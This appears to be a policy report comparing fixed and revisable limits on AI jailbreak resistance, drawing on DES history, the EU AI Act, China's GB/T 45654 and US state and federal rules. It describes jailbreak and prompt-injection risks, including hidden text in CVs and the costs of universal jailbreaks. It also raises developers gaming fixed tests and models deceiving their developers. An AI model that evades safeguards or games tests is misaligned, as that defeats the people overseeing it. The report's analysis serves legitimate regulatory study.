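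After the episode, Anthropic opened a program for reporting possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 for hacking and began setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and to share each new safeguard for independent testing. It also called for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

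*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework in August for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it. Outside researchers therefore can't check whether the Amazon report would have been grounds for withdrawing Fable 5 under that framework.

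## What are the arguments for fixed limits and for revised ones?

Companies can plan around a fixed limit, and regulators can enforce it cheaply, but it gives less protection as attackers improve. Most arguments for fixed limits only support making limits precise, and a regulator can set a precise limit that changes on a known date. The main practical problem with revised limits is that agencies may promise reviews and never hold them, or hold them and change nothing.

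### Why keep a limit fixed?

Developers have to build safeguards before a model's release, so they need to know early which test it must pass. If a regulator lowers the permitted attack success rate from 5% to 2% a month before launch, a company may have to delay a product that meets the old limit. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010), a study of how US agencies update old rules, speculates that companies would rather have a badly designed rule than a changing one that upsets their plans.

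A fixed number is also easy to enforce. An official can compare a test result with a 5% limit in minutes. Deciding whether safeguards are "adequate against current attacks" takes expert advice, which the company can dispute.

Under a fixed limit, companies that release similar models at different times have to meet the same standard. If the regulator tightens the limit in June, a company that releases a model in September has to do more than a rival did in March. McCray and colleagues raise the related question of whether an agency can fairly make people comply with a rule it may soon soften or remove.

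Fixed tests also allow comparisons between years. Anthropic gave Fable 5 and two earlier models the same automated test. Without that, it could not have shown that Fable 5 resisted hacking requests better than the other two.

One argument for fixed limits is that each review gives companies another chance to lobby for a looser limit. McCray and colleagues suspect that public-interest groups rarely call for reviews because they expect to do worse than companies in repeated contests. But companies can also lobby when the regulator first sets a limit, and a fixed limit would preserve any loose value they win then.

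### When is a precise rule worth its cost?

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gives an economic answer. In Kaplow's terms, a rule settles what the law requires before anyone acts, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as a duty to drive safely, leaves a court or an official to decide afterwards. (This is a different use of the word from "technical standard".)

Rules usually take more work to create, because the regulator has to work out the right value in advance. Standards usually take more work to use, because each company has to guess what the standard requires and someone has to judge each case. People are also more likely to do what the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires.

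A precise limit can justify its higher development cost when people apply it often. Suppose a limit on jailbreaks costs $2 million to develop and $10,000 to apply to each model, while a general duty to have adequate safeguards costs $500,000 to develop and $60,000 to apply to each model. The limit costs $1.5 million more to develop but saves $50,000 per model, so the savings cover the difference after 30 models.

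If attackers make the limit obsolete every year and each update costs $1 million, the regulator needs 20 models a year just to cover the cost of updates. A limit that applies to every chatbot and agent on sale would easily reach that number, but one that applies only to the few most capable models might not.

Kaplow's comparison supports settling requirements before companies act, but not leaving them unchanged afterwards. In June 2026, Anthropic learned what the government would not accept only after releasing Fable 5. If officials had published a limit that January, it would have avoided this problem equally well whether it was permanent or due for revision the next January.

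### Why revise it?

The first reason to revise limits is that attackers improve. Suppose a rule requires a model to withstand 40 hours of expert attack with a specified set of tools. If attackers later get software that does the same work in a quarter of the time, a model that barely passes may withstand them for only about 10 hours.

Companies can also aim at a known number instead of the safety it represents. Suppose a law banned universal jailbreaks and defined them, as FAR.AI does, as those that succeed on more than 75% of the requests in an area. A developer could comply by reliably blocking 30% of the requests, even if an attacker still got answers to the other 70%. There is no sign that any developer has done this, but the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke show that a good score on a public test can be weak evidence of safety.

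A limit can also become too strict, as the 7,500-token cap in the earlier example would have once context windows grew. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) is a set of comments on that draft, published by the Institute for Law & AI. Arnold and Bernardo warn that a limit based on how much computation a developer uses to train a model may come to cover harmless systems, miss dangerous ones, or do both. They conclude that laws need thresholds even though every threshold will become obsolete.

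Reviews can also lead to better evidence. McCray and colleagues argue that when everyone treats a decision as permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for research on whether it was right. If testers knew a regulator would reconsider a limit in two years, they would have a reason to measure how quickly the cost of finding a jailbreak was changing.

Schrepel (2025), a law professor in Amsterdam, goes further in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, arguing that no rule for AI can last unchanged because models gain abilities that nobody predicted. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which lawmakers were still drafting when they had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. This shows that lawmakers can fail to foresee a major change, but Schrepel didn't test whether laws with more ways to adapt produce better results.

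### Reviews that never happen

McCray and colleagues collected 32 American efforts to revisit existing rules, mostly in environment, health and safety. They looked for planned adaptation, their term for when an agency commits in advance to a review and gathers new evidence for it. Only five efforts qualified, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

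In six other cases, agencies had promised reviews every two, three or five years, but the researchers couldn't confirm that any had taken place. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects. Others did the opposite, such as a highway safety program that published a series of studies but apparently never used them to adjust the rules. The search was informal and limited to the United States, so it may have missed good examples.

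Even the most developed of the five programs, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) review of air quality standards, ran late. Congress required a review every five years, but the EPA missed that schedule and began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. It eventually completed reviews for six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others.

Regular revision also depends on funding. An independent panel of scientists used to revise the recommended daily amounts of vitamins and other nutrients about every five years. It lost its core government funding after 1995, and each review then had to wait until someone found sponsors for it.

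Schrepel compared the wording of eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 against fourteen criteria and found their review provisions weak.

| Provision | Number of the eight laws |
|---|---|
| Requires some data on the law's effects | About three-quarters |
| Requires reports that computers can process | 2 |
| Requires monitoring in real time | 1 |
| Has phrases such as "where appropriate" that make reviews optional | 6 |
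| Lets anyone but the European Commission start a revision | 0 |

Schrepel also considers the usual interval of three to five years far too long for AI. The table shows what the laws require, not how well the reviews work. The Commission could do an optional review thoroughly, and the American cases show that an agency can ignore a compulsory one. But outsiders can sue to enforce a firm deadline, as they did with the EPA, while an agency that must act only "where appropriate" can more easily defend doing nothing.

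### Limits on the regulator's discretion

Legislators may hesitate to let an agency change a limit. Arnold and Bernardo identify three worries: companies can't plan for unpredictable changes, the agency may extend the law to things it was never meant to cover, and its staff may not know enough to choose a good value. They propose procedures to address each worry.

They recommend preventing overreach with a purpose clause that states what future updates may cover. For example, a law could allow revisions only to stop AI systems from helping with weapons capable of mass casualties. The agency could then tighten the limit when attackers found jailbreaks that required fewer resources, but couldn't use it to regulate rudeness in chatbots. The law could also specify which data and criteria the agency must consider.

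Suggested ways to make changes predictable include reviews at regular intervals, consistent timelines, and notice with a chance to comment. Regular dates help because a company can plan for a possible change each January more easily than for one that may come at any time. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*, the report of a 2016 conference, describes how companies cope with changing rules as one of the conference's two main questions.

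To ensure expertise, Arnold and Bernardo would name a competent body to make updates and give it enough staff, data and outside advice. Agency officials told McCray and colleagues that they already lacked the money to write new rules, let alone revisit old ones. If a law requires reviews without funding them, those reviews may also never happen.

These procedures can delay urgent changes. A 60-day public comment period makes sense for a yearly revision, but it is a long wait if an attack is already spreading. Arnold and Bernardo therefore also want the agency to be able to make quick updates between scheduled reviews. Quick updates bring back some of the unpredictability that the regular dates were meant to remove, so a law would need to specify what justifies one.

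None of this fully prevents capture, in which the companies an agency regulates gain influence over its decisions. McCray and colleagues found that all five successful programs protected against it by separating the people who assessed the evidence from those who changed the rules. In American air safety, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides what aircraft makers must do. The Board was part of the Department of Transportation until 1975. Congress made it independent that year, after cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight in 1974 and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation agency and the White House of having resisted the Board's recommendations.

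CAISI's testers work for the Commerce Department, which also ordered the restrictions on Fable 5. That puts them closer to the officials who act on their results than the five programs' standard allows.

### The 56-bit encryption key

The history of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a useful test of both arguments. The US government adopted DES in 1977 to protect sensitive but unclassified data, and banks later relied on it heavily. DES scrambles a message with a secret key of 56 ones and zeros, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. An attacker can try them all, and the key's length works as a safety limit because it determines how long that search takes.

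Critics of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) said at the start that computers would soon be fast enough to make its 56-bit key too short. The government's standards bureau, now called NIST, replied that the key was adequate for the standard's expected life and promised a review every five years, according to NIST's history of the project, *Data Encryption Standard*. The critics answered that some data would stay sensitive for longer than five years and that DES would be very hard to change once many people used it.

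Experts could estimate the cost of an attack on the DES cipher well before anyone built the machine. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976) estimated that a machine able to try every key in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and would not exist before 1990. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a design for a $20 million machine, according to Clayton, a security researcher at Cambridge. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) described a much cheaper one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine that won a public contest in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the keys.

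| Year | Machine | Cost | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman's design | $20 million | About a day |
| 1994 | Wiener's design | $1 million | 3.5 hours on average |
| 1998 | EFF's working machine | Under $250,000 | About 4.5 days on average |

Doubling the number of chips halves the search time, so one can estimate the cost of finding a key in a day. It was $20 million in 1977, about $150,000 with Wiener's design, and about $1.1 million with copies of EFF's machine. The 56-bit limit always required the same amount of work, but that work became much cheaper.

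NIST reviewed DES in 1983, 1987 and 1993, and kept it each time. NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) explains that in 1993 the agency still considered the key long enough for the standard's expected life. The agency also knew it could strengthen DES when needed by encrypting each message three times with different keys. In its 1993 notice, NIST promised to consider stronger alternatives in 1998, when DES would be over twenty years old, compared with an original estimated life of 15 years.

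After EFF's demonstration, NIST limited ordinary DES to older systems. It approved a replacement in 2001 and withdrew DES in 2005, seven years after the demonstration. According to the Federal Register's *Announcing Approval of the Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3* (2005), three of the 15 people and organisations that commented on the withdrawal opposed it because they and others had invested heavily in DES. Critics had predicted this difficulty in the 1970s.

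The case for revision is stronger, because the DES limit was adequate in 1977 but not in 1998. However, NIST kept the limit after each of three scheduled reviews and changed its policy only after a public demonstration. Keeping DES unchanged also produced evidence that a safeguard revised every week can't accumulate. Because the design was public and stayed the same, researchers studied it for decades, and the algorithm itself held up very well.

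The comparison with prompts fails in several ways. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys to search, but no setting in a language model multiplies an attacker's work by a known amount. Engineers could forecast chip prices years ahead, but nobody can forecast when someone will think of a new jailbreak, which may reduce an attack from hours of expert work to minutes. An attacker who finds one DES key has to start again for the next, whereas anyone can reuse a published jailbreak with almost no effort. On the other hand, many organisations had built DES into their equipment, while a developer can replace a filter in about a day. A limit on jailbreaks may therefore need more frequent reviews than DES had, and companies should be able to adjust to a new value more quickly.

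### Anthropic's shorter disclosure window

A more recent change, which took effect much faster, shortened the time Anthropic waits before publishing security flaws it finds in other people's software. Anthropic first reports each flaw privately, and the deadline gives the software's maintainers time to repair it and a reason not to ignore it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on November 16, cuts this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and to 45 for all others.

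The old period was based on the assumptions that repairs happened at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic says neither is true any more, because models can help write repairs, and if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

An invented example shows why the right number of days can change. Suppose an attacker has a 0.2% chance each day of finding a flaw that Anthropic has reported. Over a 90-day window, the chance is about 16%. If better models raise the daily chance to 1%, the 90-day chance rises to 60%. A 30-day window would reduce it to 26%, and Anthropic would have to shorten the window to about 18 days to bring it back to 16%.

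Anthropic also limited the disruption by giving about six weeks' notice and letting reports already in progress on January 1, 2027 keep their old deadlines. Maintainers of hard-to-update software, such as software for critical infrastructure, can agree on a different timetable. A separate seven-day window for flaws that attackers are already exploiting stays the same.

Advocates of fixed limits could still object to how Anthropic chose the new value. It published no figures on how often others rediscover the same flaws, so outsiders can't judge whether 30 days is better than 20 or 60. It also hadn't always kept to the old 90-day limit. Some serious flaws had passed that deadline unpublished, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extra pressure falls on maintainers, who didn't set the policy, although Anthropic offers them guidance, suggested repairs where possible and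 some free tools.

This comparison with prompts has three weaknesses. Installing a repair removes a software flaw, but blocking a jailbreak may leave close variants working. Anthropic can change its own policy by announcing it, whereas a regulator may have to consult the public and defend its decision in court. Faster repairs made a shorter window easier to meet, while a stricter limit on jailbreaks may force developers to block more harmless requests.

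### A fixed goal with revisable numbers

A regulator could combine the two approaches by keeping the goal fixed and revising the numbers and tests used to pursue it. Schrepel recommends a similar division, in which basic principles stay stable and officials can update technical thresholds quickly.

American air standards developed in this way. The goal of protecting health stayed the same, but the EPA changed both what it measured and how much it allowed. Its early particle rules covered all sizes. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, it switched to those up to 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those up to 2.5 micrometres.

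The goal has to be precise enough to constrain the numbers. The standards bureau had said that DES was adequate against "any practical attack", which left room for judgement about what was practical. Suppose the goal had been that finding a key in a day must cost at least $10 million. The 56-bit key would have met that goal in 1977, when Diffie and Hellman estimated the cost at $20 million, but not by 1994, when Wiener's design implied a cost of about $150,000. NIST would still have had to choose a replacement, but it couldn't have kept the old key without admitting that it missed the goal.

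A similar goal for prompts would be harder to verify. A law might require that finding a universal jailbreak for biological weapons cost at least $100,000. FAR.AI's figure of over $14,000 for the two strongest models is a lower bound, so it wouldn't show whether they comply. Testers could show that a model misses the goal by finding a jailbreak for less than $100,000, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that the model meets it.

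Changing the test also makes it harder to compare results between years, but a regulator can reduce this problem by running the old and new tests once on the same model. Suppose attacks on that model succeed 2% of the time in the old test and 9% in the new one. If attacks on its successor succeed 6% of the time in the new test the next year, the regulator can tell that resistance has improved, even though 6% looks worse than 2%.

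Officials could also weaken the law by choosing an easier test, even if they leave the law's goal unchanged. The procedures that Arnold and Bernardo recommend for thresholds, including public notice and stated criteria, should therefore apply to tests too. Independent testers could check whether a proposed test misses attacks that the old one caught.

Even the goal may need to change eventually. If a law's goal had been to stop models from searching source code for security flaws, changing the pass mark would not have let Anthropic allow such searches in Fable 5.1. A legislature could reserve changes to the goal for itself, so that an agency couldn't redefine the harm whenever a test gave inconvenient results. But a wrong goal would then take longer to correct.

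## How do current laws and standards set and review limits?

None of the main AI laws and standards in the EU, China and the United States sets a minimum for how well a system must withstand an adaptive attacker. EU law requires an "appropriate" level of protection but gives no number. California makes large developers write their own limits and review them every year. China comes closest to a numerical limit, with fixed pass marks and test questions that change every month, but its tests needn't include attackers who adapt. None of these rules caps the length of a user's input.

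### Which models do the laws cover?

The best-known numbers in AI law are thresholds for the computation used to train a model. They determine which models a law covers, but not how well those models must resist attacks.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could harm public health or security on a large scale. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. At 100 trillion operations a second each, 10,000 chips would take about four months to reach that threshold.

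Models above the threshold are presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold this way if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model's actual capabilities don't pose systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary from Technology's Legal Edge.

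Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation it adopts itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets out the procedure. After the Commission gives notice of the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, have three months to object and can extend this by three more. A new threshold could therefore take effect within three to six months, or sooner if both say they won't object.

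The Commission had reason to use this power. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models urged it to update the threshold or consider thresholds based on capabilities. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which they had written for about 5 to 15 companies, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still had the same threshold.

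A fixed compute threshold can also miss dangerous models, as Arnold and Bernardo warned. Suppose a model that gives useful help with hacking takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2025, and better training methods halve that amount every year. By 2028, a developer could train an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the threshold. The Commission would then have to designate that model individually or lower the threshold for all models.

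California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither threshold prevents a developer from releasing a model that an expert can jailbreak in ten minutes. Crossing one only places duties on the developer, and those duties determine how much protection the model needs.

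### The EU's rule for high-risk systems

The AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including safety functions in certain products and sensitive tasks such as sorting job applications. The CV-scoring model from the earlier prompt injection example would probably count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires such a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle. The system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use or outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, its safeguards must also deal with "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Hidden text in a CV fits that description, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection by name. It is less clear how far the article covers jailbreaks, because the attacker may be an authorised user rather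 than a third party.

Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate, minimum cost to break a system, or number of hours a system must withstand attack. It requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its resistance to attack. A recruiter could therefore learn how often the tool ranks CVs correctly without learning how often hidden text makes it rank them incorrectly.

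The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure robustness. Until those exist, providers and regulators must decide case by case what is appropriate. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues found shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers the most capable models. They wanted to bring the law's terms closer to those used by machine-learning researchers, partly to help benchmark writers.

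The amended AI Act treats a system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The EU planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The July regulation moved the date to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

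Even then, systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. If a company starts selling a CV-scoring tool in November 2027 and keeps its design the same, it could still sell that tool in 2029 without meeting Article 15, although attackers would have had two more years to learn how to fool it. The company might postpone a major improvement to avoid the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030.

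The exemption depends on changes to the product. A rule meant to keep up with attackers would also need a trigger based on new attacks.

### Adversarial testing and the code of practice

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to run evaluations that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing, to find and reduce those risks. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, this duty has applied since August 2025 and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026.

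Article 55 sets no pass mark, such as a minimum cost to jailbreak a model. A regulator using it against Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI estimated would cost $58 to jailbreak, would have to argue that the developer had tested the model inadequately or done too little about the risks.

The phrase "state of the art" sets a relative threshold. If most leading developers start testing with adaptive attackers, a company that still relies on static tests may fall short even though the law hasn't changed. But a standard based on the best available practice improves only as fast as that practice does. If attackers improve faster than any developer's defences, every developer could meet the standard and still be poorly protected.

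The code of practice, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, partly addresses this problem. Its Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match the capabilities of the people likely to misuse a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Testers may have to adjust their prompts, tools, computing power and the number of requests they can send. If real attackers get better automated tools, testers who keep using the old ones no longer meet this requirement. Testing is therefore compared with what attackers can do as well as with what the best defenders do.

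The code also requires appropriate safety measures throughout a model's lifecycle, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Measure 5.1 calls for these measures to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, but doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number.

Each company that signs the code sets many of its own limits in a safety framework. It has to:

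- define and justify levels of risk, and explain which risks it considers acceptable
- describe the safeguards it would need at each level
- estimate when its models will exceed the highest level that any of them has reached so far
- choose trigger points for additional lighter tests, such as a certain date or amount of training.

The estimate makes a company think about a limit before it needs one. But the estimate concerns the risks of future models, and a model can also become more dangerous when someone discovers a new jailbreak.

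According to another law firm's summary, BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies have to assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to doubt that the frameworks are adequate or that they are following them. A jailbreak that defeats a company's main safeguards could be a reason for an early assessment. For its most capable models, a company also has to send the Commission's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

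When a company changes its framework, it must record what changed and why, with a date and version number. The AI Office can use this record to check whether a company loosened a limit shortly before releasing a model that would have failed the old limit, but the record helps outsiders only if they can see it.

The code itself has no comparable timetable. Its lead drafters recommended reviewing the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years, with immediate emergency updates only in very rare cases. The AI Act, as amended in July, requires the Commission to monitor the codes "regularly" and publish its assessment of whether they are adequate, but sets no interval.

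### A ban that covers attempts to get around safeguards

The EU's most specific duty to respond to successful attacks concerns sexual images. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers products made for that purpose, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

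Adequate safeguards must reliably prevent the images, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that people observe or report. An explanatory passage in the European Union's regulation describes adequate safeguards as matching the state of the art and demonstrably preventing the images or sufficiently reducing their likelihood. The passage also covers foreseeable ways of getting around the safeguards without significant technical modification, which include many jailbreaks, although it doesn't use that word.

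Suppose an image generator refuses a direct request for a banned image but produces one when the user rewords the request. If that rewording was foreseeable, the provider may have broken the ban by releasing the product without protection against it. If the technique is new, the provider still has to take reasonable corrective measures once someone reports it. The provider's duty probably wouldn't cover a user who retrains the model to remove its refusals, because that is a significant technical change.

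Here the goal stays fixed, while the required protection can change with known attacks and available defences. The law doesn't require any particular filter, though the explanatory passage suggests several measures, including refusal training, guardrails on prompts and filters on outputs. Because the ban took effect only days ago, nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will interpret "reasonable and adequate". Providers also can't work out in advance whether, for example, one successful attack in 10,000 attempts is acceptable.

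### The EU's review dates

*Article 112* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to review different parts of the Act at different intervals. Every year, the Commission considers whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on broader changes to the high-risk categories, transparency duties and supervision. The first report on the whole Act is due by August 2029, with another every four years.

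The annual review could add a new use of AI to the high-risk list, but it doesn't cover the level of robustness that Article 15 requires. Any review of that level would have to wait for the general report, 20 months after Article 15 starts to apply to systems such as CV-scoring tools. The Commission has to propose changes with that report only "where appropriate", one of the phrases Schrepel criticised for making revisions optional.

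EU legislators can also act outside this timetable, as they did in July 2026. They added the ban on intimate images in response to the spread of "nudification" apps and postponed the high-risk rules in the same regulation.

### China's fixed pass marks and monthly updates

China has the clearest example of fixed numbers combined with scheduled updates. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, is a national standard for public services that generate text, images, audio or video. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and builds on technical guidance that a Chinese standards committee published in February 2024.

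The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the standard as recommended, so it isn't legally binding in itself. But companies have a practical reason to follow it, because it supports the registration, testing and evaluation of services that could influence public opinion.

| Part of the test | Minimum size | Pass mark | Minimum frequency of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library of forbidden keywords | 10,000 keywords | None | Weekly |
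| Questions that test generated content | 2,000 questions | At least 90% of sampled replies contain none of the listed risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | It refuses at least 95% | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | It refuses no more than 5% | Monthly |

To test generated content, assessors pick at least 1,000 questions at random and check the replies by hand. They also check the replies to at least 1,000 questions automatically. At least 90% of the replies must pass each check. For each of the two refusal tests, assessors pick at least 300 questions.

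A company cannot pass by blocking everything, because refusals are marked separately. A model that refused all 300 forbidden questions would still fail if it also refused more than 15 of the 300 questions it should answer. The permitted questions cover subjects where a cautious filter might block too much, such as China's political system, culture, history and ethnic groups.

The 31 listed risks range from inciting subversion to discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in medical services. A 90% score therefore measures how often a service avoids a wide range of forbidden or poor content, rather than how hard it is to jailbreak. The standard's minimum numbers of questions for each risk add up to only 1,130, so whoever compiles the set can choose the subjects of the other 870.

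A fixed pass mark can become stricter when the questions change. Suppose a service passes in January with a score of 93%. In February, testers replace a tenth of the questions with newly discovered attacks, and the unchanged service handles only 40% of those safely. If it still scores 93% on the rest, its overall score falls to 87.7% and it fails.

If the testers had replaced only 2% of the questions, the service would have scored 91.9% and passed. The standard requires updates that are timely and meet actual cybersecurity needs, but it doesn't specify how many questions must change, so a company could follow the monthly schedule and still learn little about new attacks.

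The questions also stay the same between updates. The assessors send a sample of them and count the results, but they don't have to change a question after the model refuses it, so a pass is weak evidence that the model can resist adaptive attackers. The permitted error rate is fairly high too. If a model has an independent 5% chance of answering each forbidden question, someone who asks 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

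The standard addresses prompt-based attacks elsewhere, by requiring providers to continuously monitor inputs to prevent "injection attacks" and other malicious inputs. Assessors check for a monitoring system, a way of detecting attacks, and logs. They don't have to attack the service themselves, and the standard sets no maximum success rate for injections, so a company with good records but a weak filter could pass this part.

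Providers also have to reassess a model after an important update, so this review is again triggered by a change to the product. Monthly question updates are the standard's main way of keeping up with attackers.

Only the authorities that issued the standard can change the pass marks, and the standard sets no date for reviewing them. China's standardisation law calls for a review of standards, generally at least every five years. The pass marks may therefore stay the same for years even though the questions change monthly.

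Many of the companies that must meet these marks, including Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Sangfor, also helped draft them. They have useful technical knowledge but also an interest in marks they can reach. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt how far authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given the intense competition between Chinese developers.

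### California and New York

California's SB 53 leaves the choice of limits to developers. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and which safeguards they apply. They must follow it, review it at least once a year, and publish any significant change, with reasons, within 30 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation.

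The fine gives a company's own limit legal force. If its framework promised that every model would withstand 40 hours of expert attack, releasing one that hadn't passed that test could break the law. But the law doesn't require the company to choose 40 hours, or any other numerical limit. A company that makes precise promises takes a greater legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" safeguards, so the law may encourage vague frameworks.

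Developers also have to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The definition mainly covers events such as deaths, injuries and models deceiving their developers. A universal jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone uses it to cause harm would generally not count. Regulators may therefore miss the evidence most useful for revising a limit early.

Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of which models and developers it covers. Legislators would still have to make the changes. The review concerns the compute and revenue thresholds, not how well safeguards must work.

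New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and review them every year. A new state office will oversee the developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Like California, New York sets no minimum resistance to jailbreaks.

### US federal rules and proposals

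The federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, argues that the result works like licensing in practice. The article cites the export-control order against Anthropic that same month.

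Officials were still keeping the framework secret in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains a limit on jailbreaks.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, may produce more detailed requirements. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' December report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Because internal controls are a company's procedures for managing its own work, these standards could require regular jailbreak testing without setting a score that a model must reach.

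Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in its December article *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
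- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models.

An approval requirement would force officials to decide how much resistance is enough, at least case by case. They could use a published number or a broad judgement like the one in June. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so any figure in the law itself could be out of date before it applied.

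### Does any regime cap input size?

The rules in force in the EU, China and California set no maximum number of tokens or turns, and neither do the reported terms of the federal proposals. Developers and operators can still choose their own caps.

China's standard has the closest equivalent. Providers must announce that they will take measures such as suspending service if a user enters illegal or harmful content repeatedly or a certain number of times in one day. Each provider chooses the number, which limits failed attempts rather than prompt length. This would hinder someone who sends hundreds of variations of a request, if the filter recognises them and the attacker doesn't switch accounts, but it wouldn't affect a single long prompt that the filter misses.

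In the EU, the explanatory passage on intimate images lists "usage restrictions" among possible safeguards, so a provider could include an input cap among its protections. Article 15 could also lead the operator of a narrow chatbot to adopt a cap if it is appropriate to the risk. But neither treats a cap as sufficient.

### The rules compared

| Rule and status in December 2026 | What it limits or requires | Number for resisting attacks | Who can change it | Review | Prompt attacks |
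|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (in force) | Decides which models have systemic risk, at 10²⁵ operations | None | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | When necessary | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (applies from December 2027 or August 2028) | Robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems | None, "appropriate" level | EU legislators | General report by August 2029, then every four years | Covers inputs designed to cause mistakes |
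| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Adversarial testing of models with systemic risk | None, "state of the art" | EU legislators | Same general reports | Requires adversarial testing |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Companies' own risk limits and safeguards | None | Companies, for their own frameworks | Frameworks every 12 months or sooner | Names jailbreaking |
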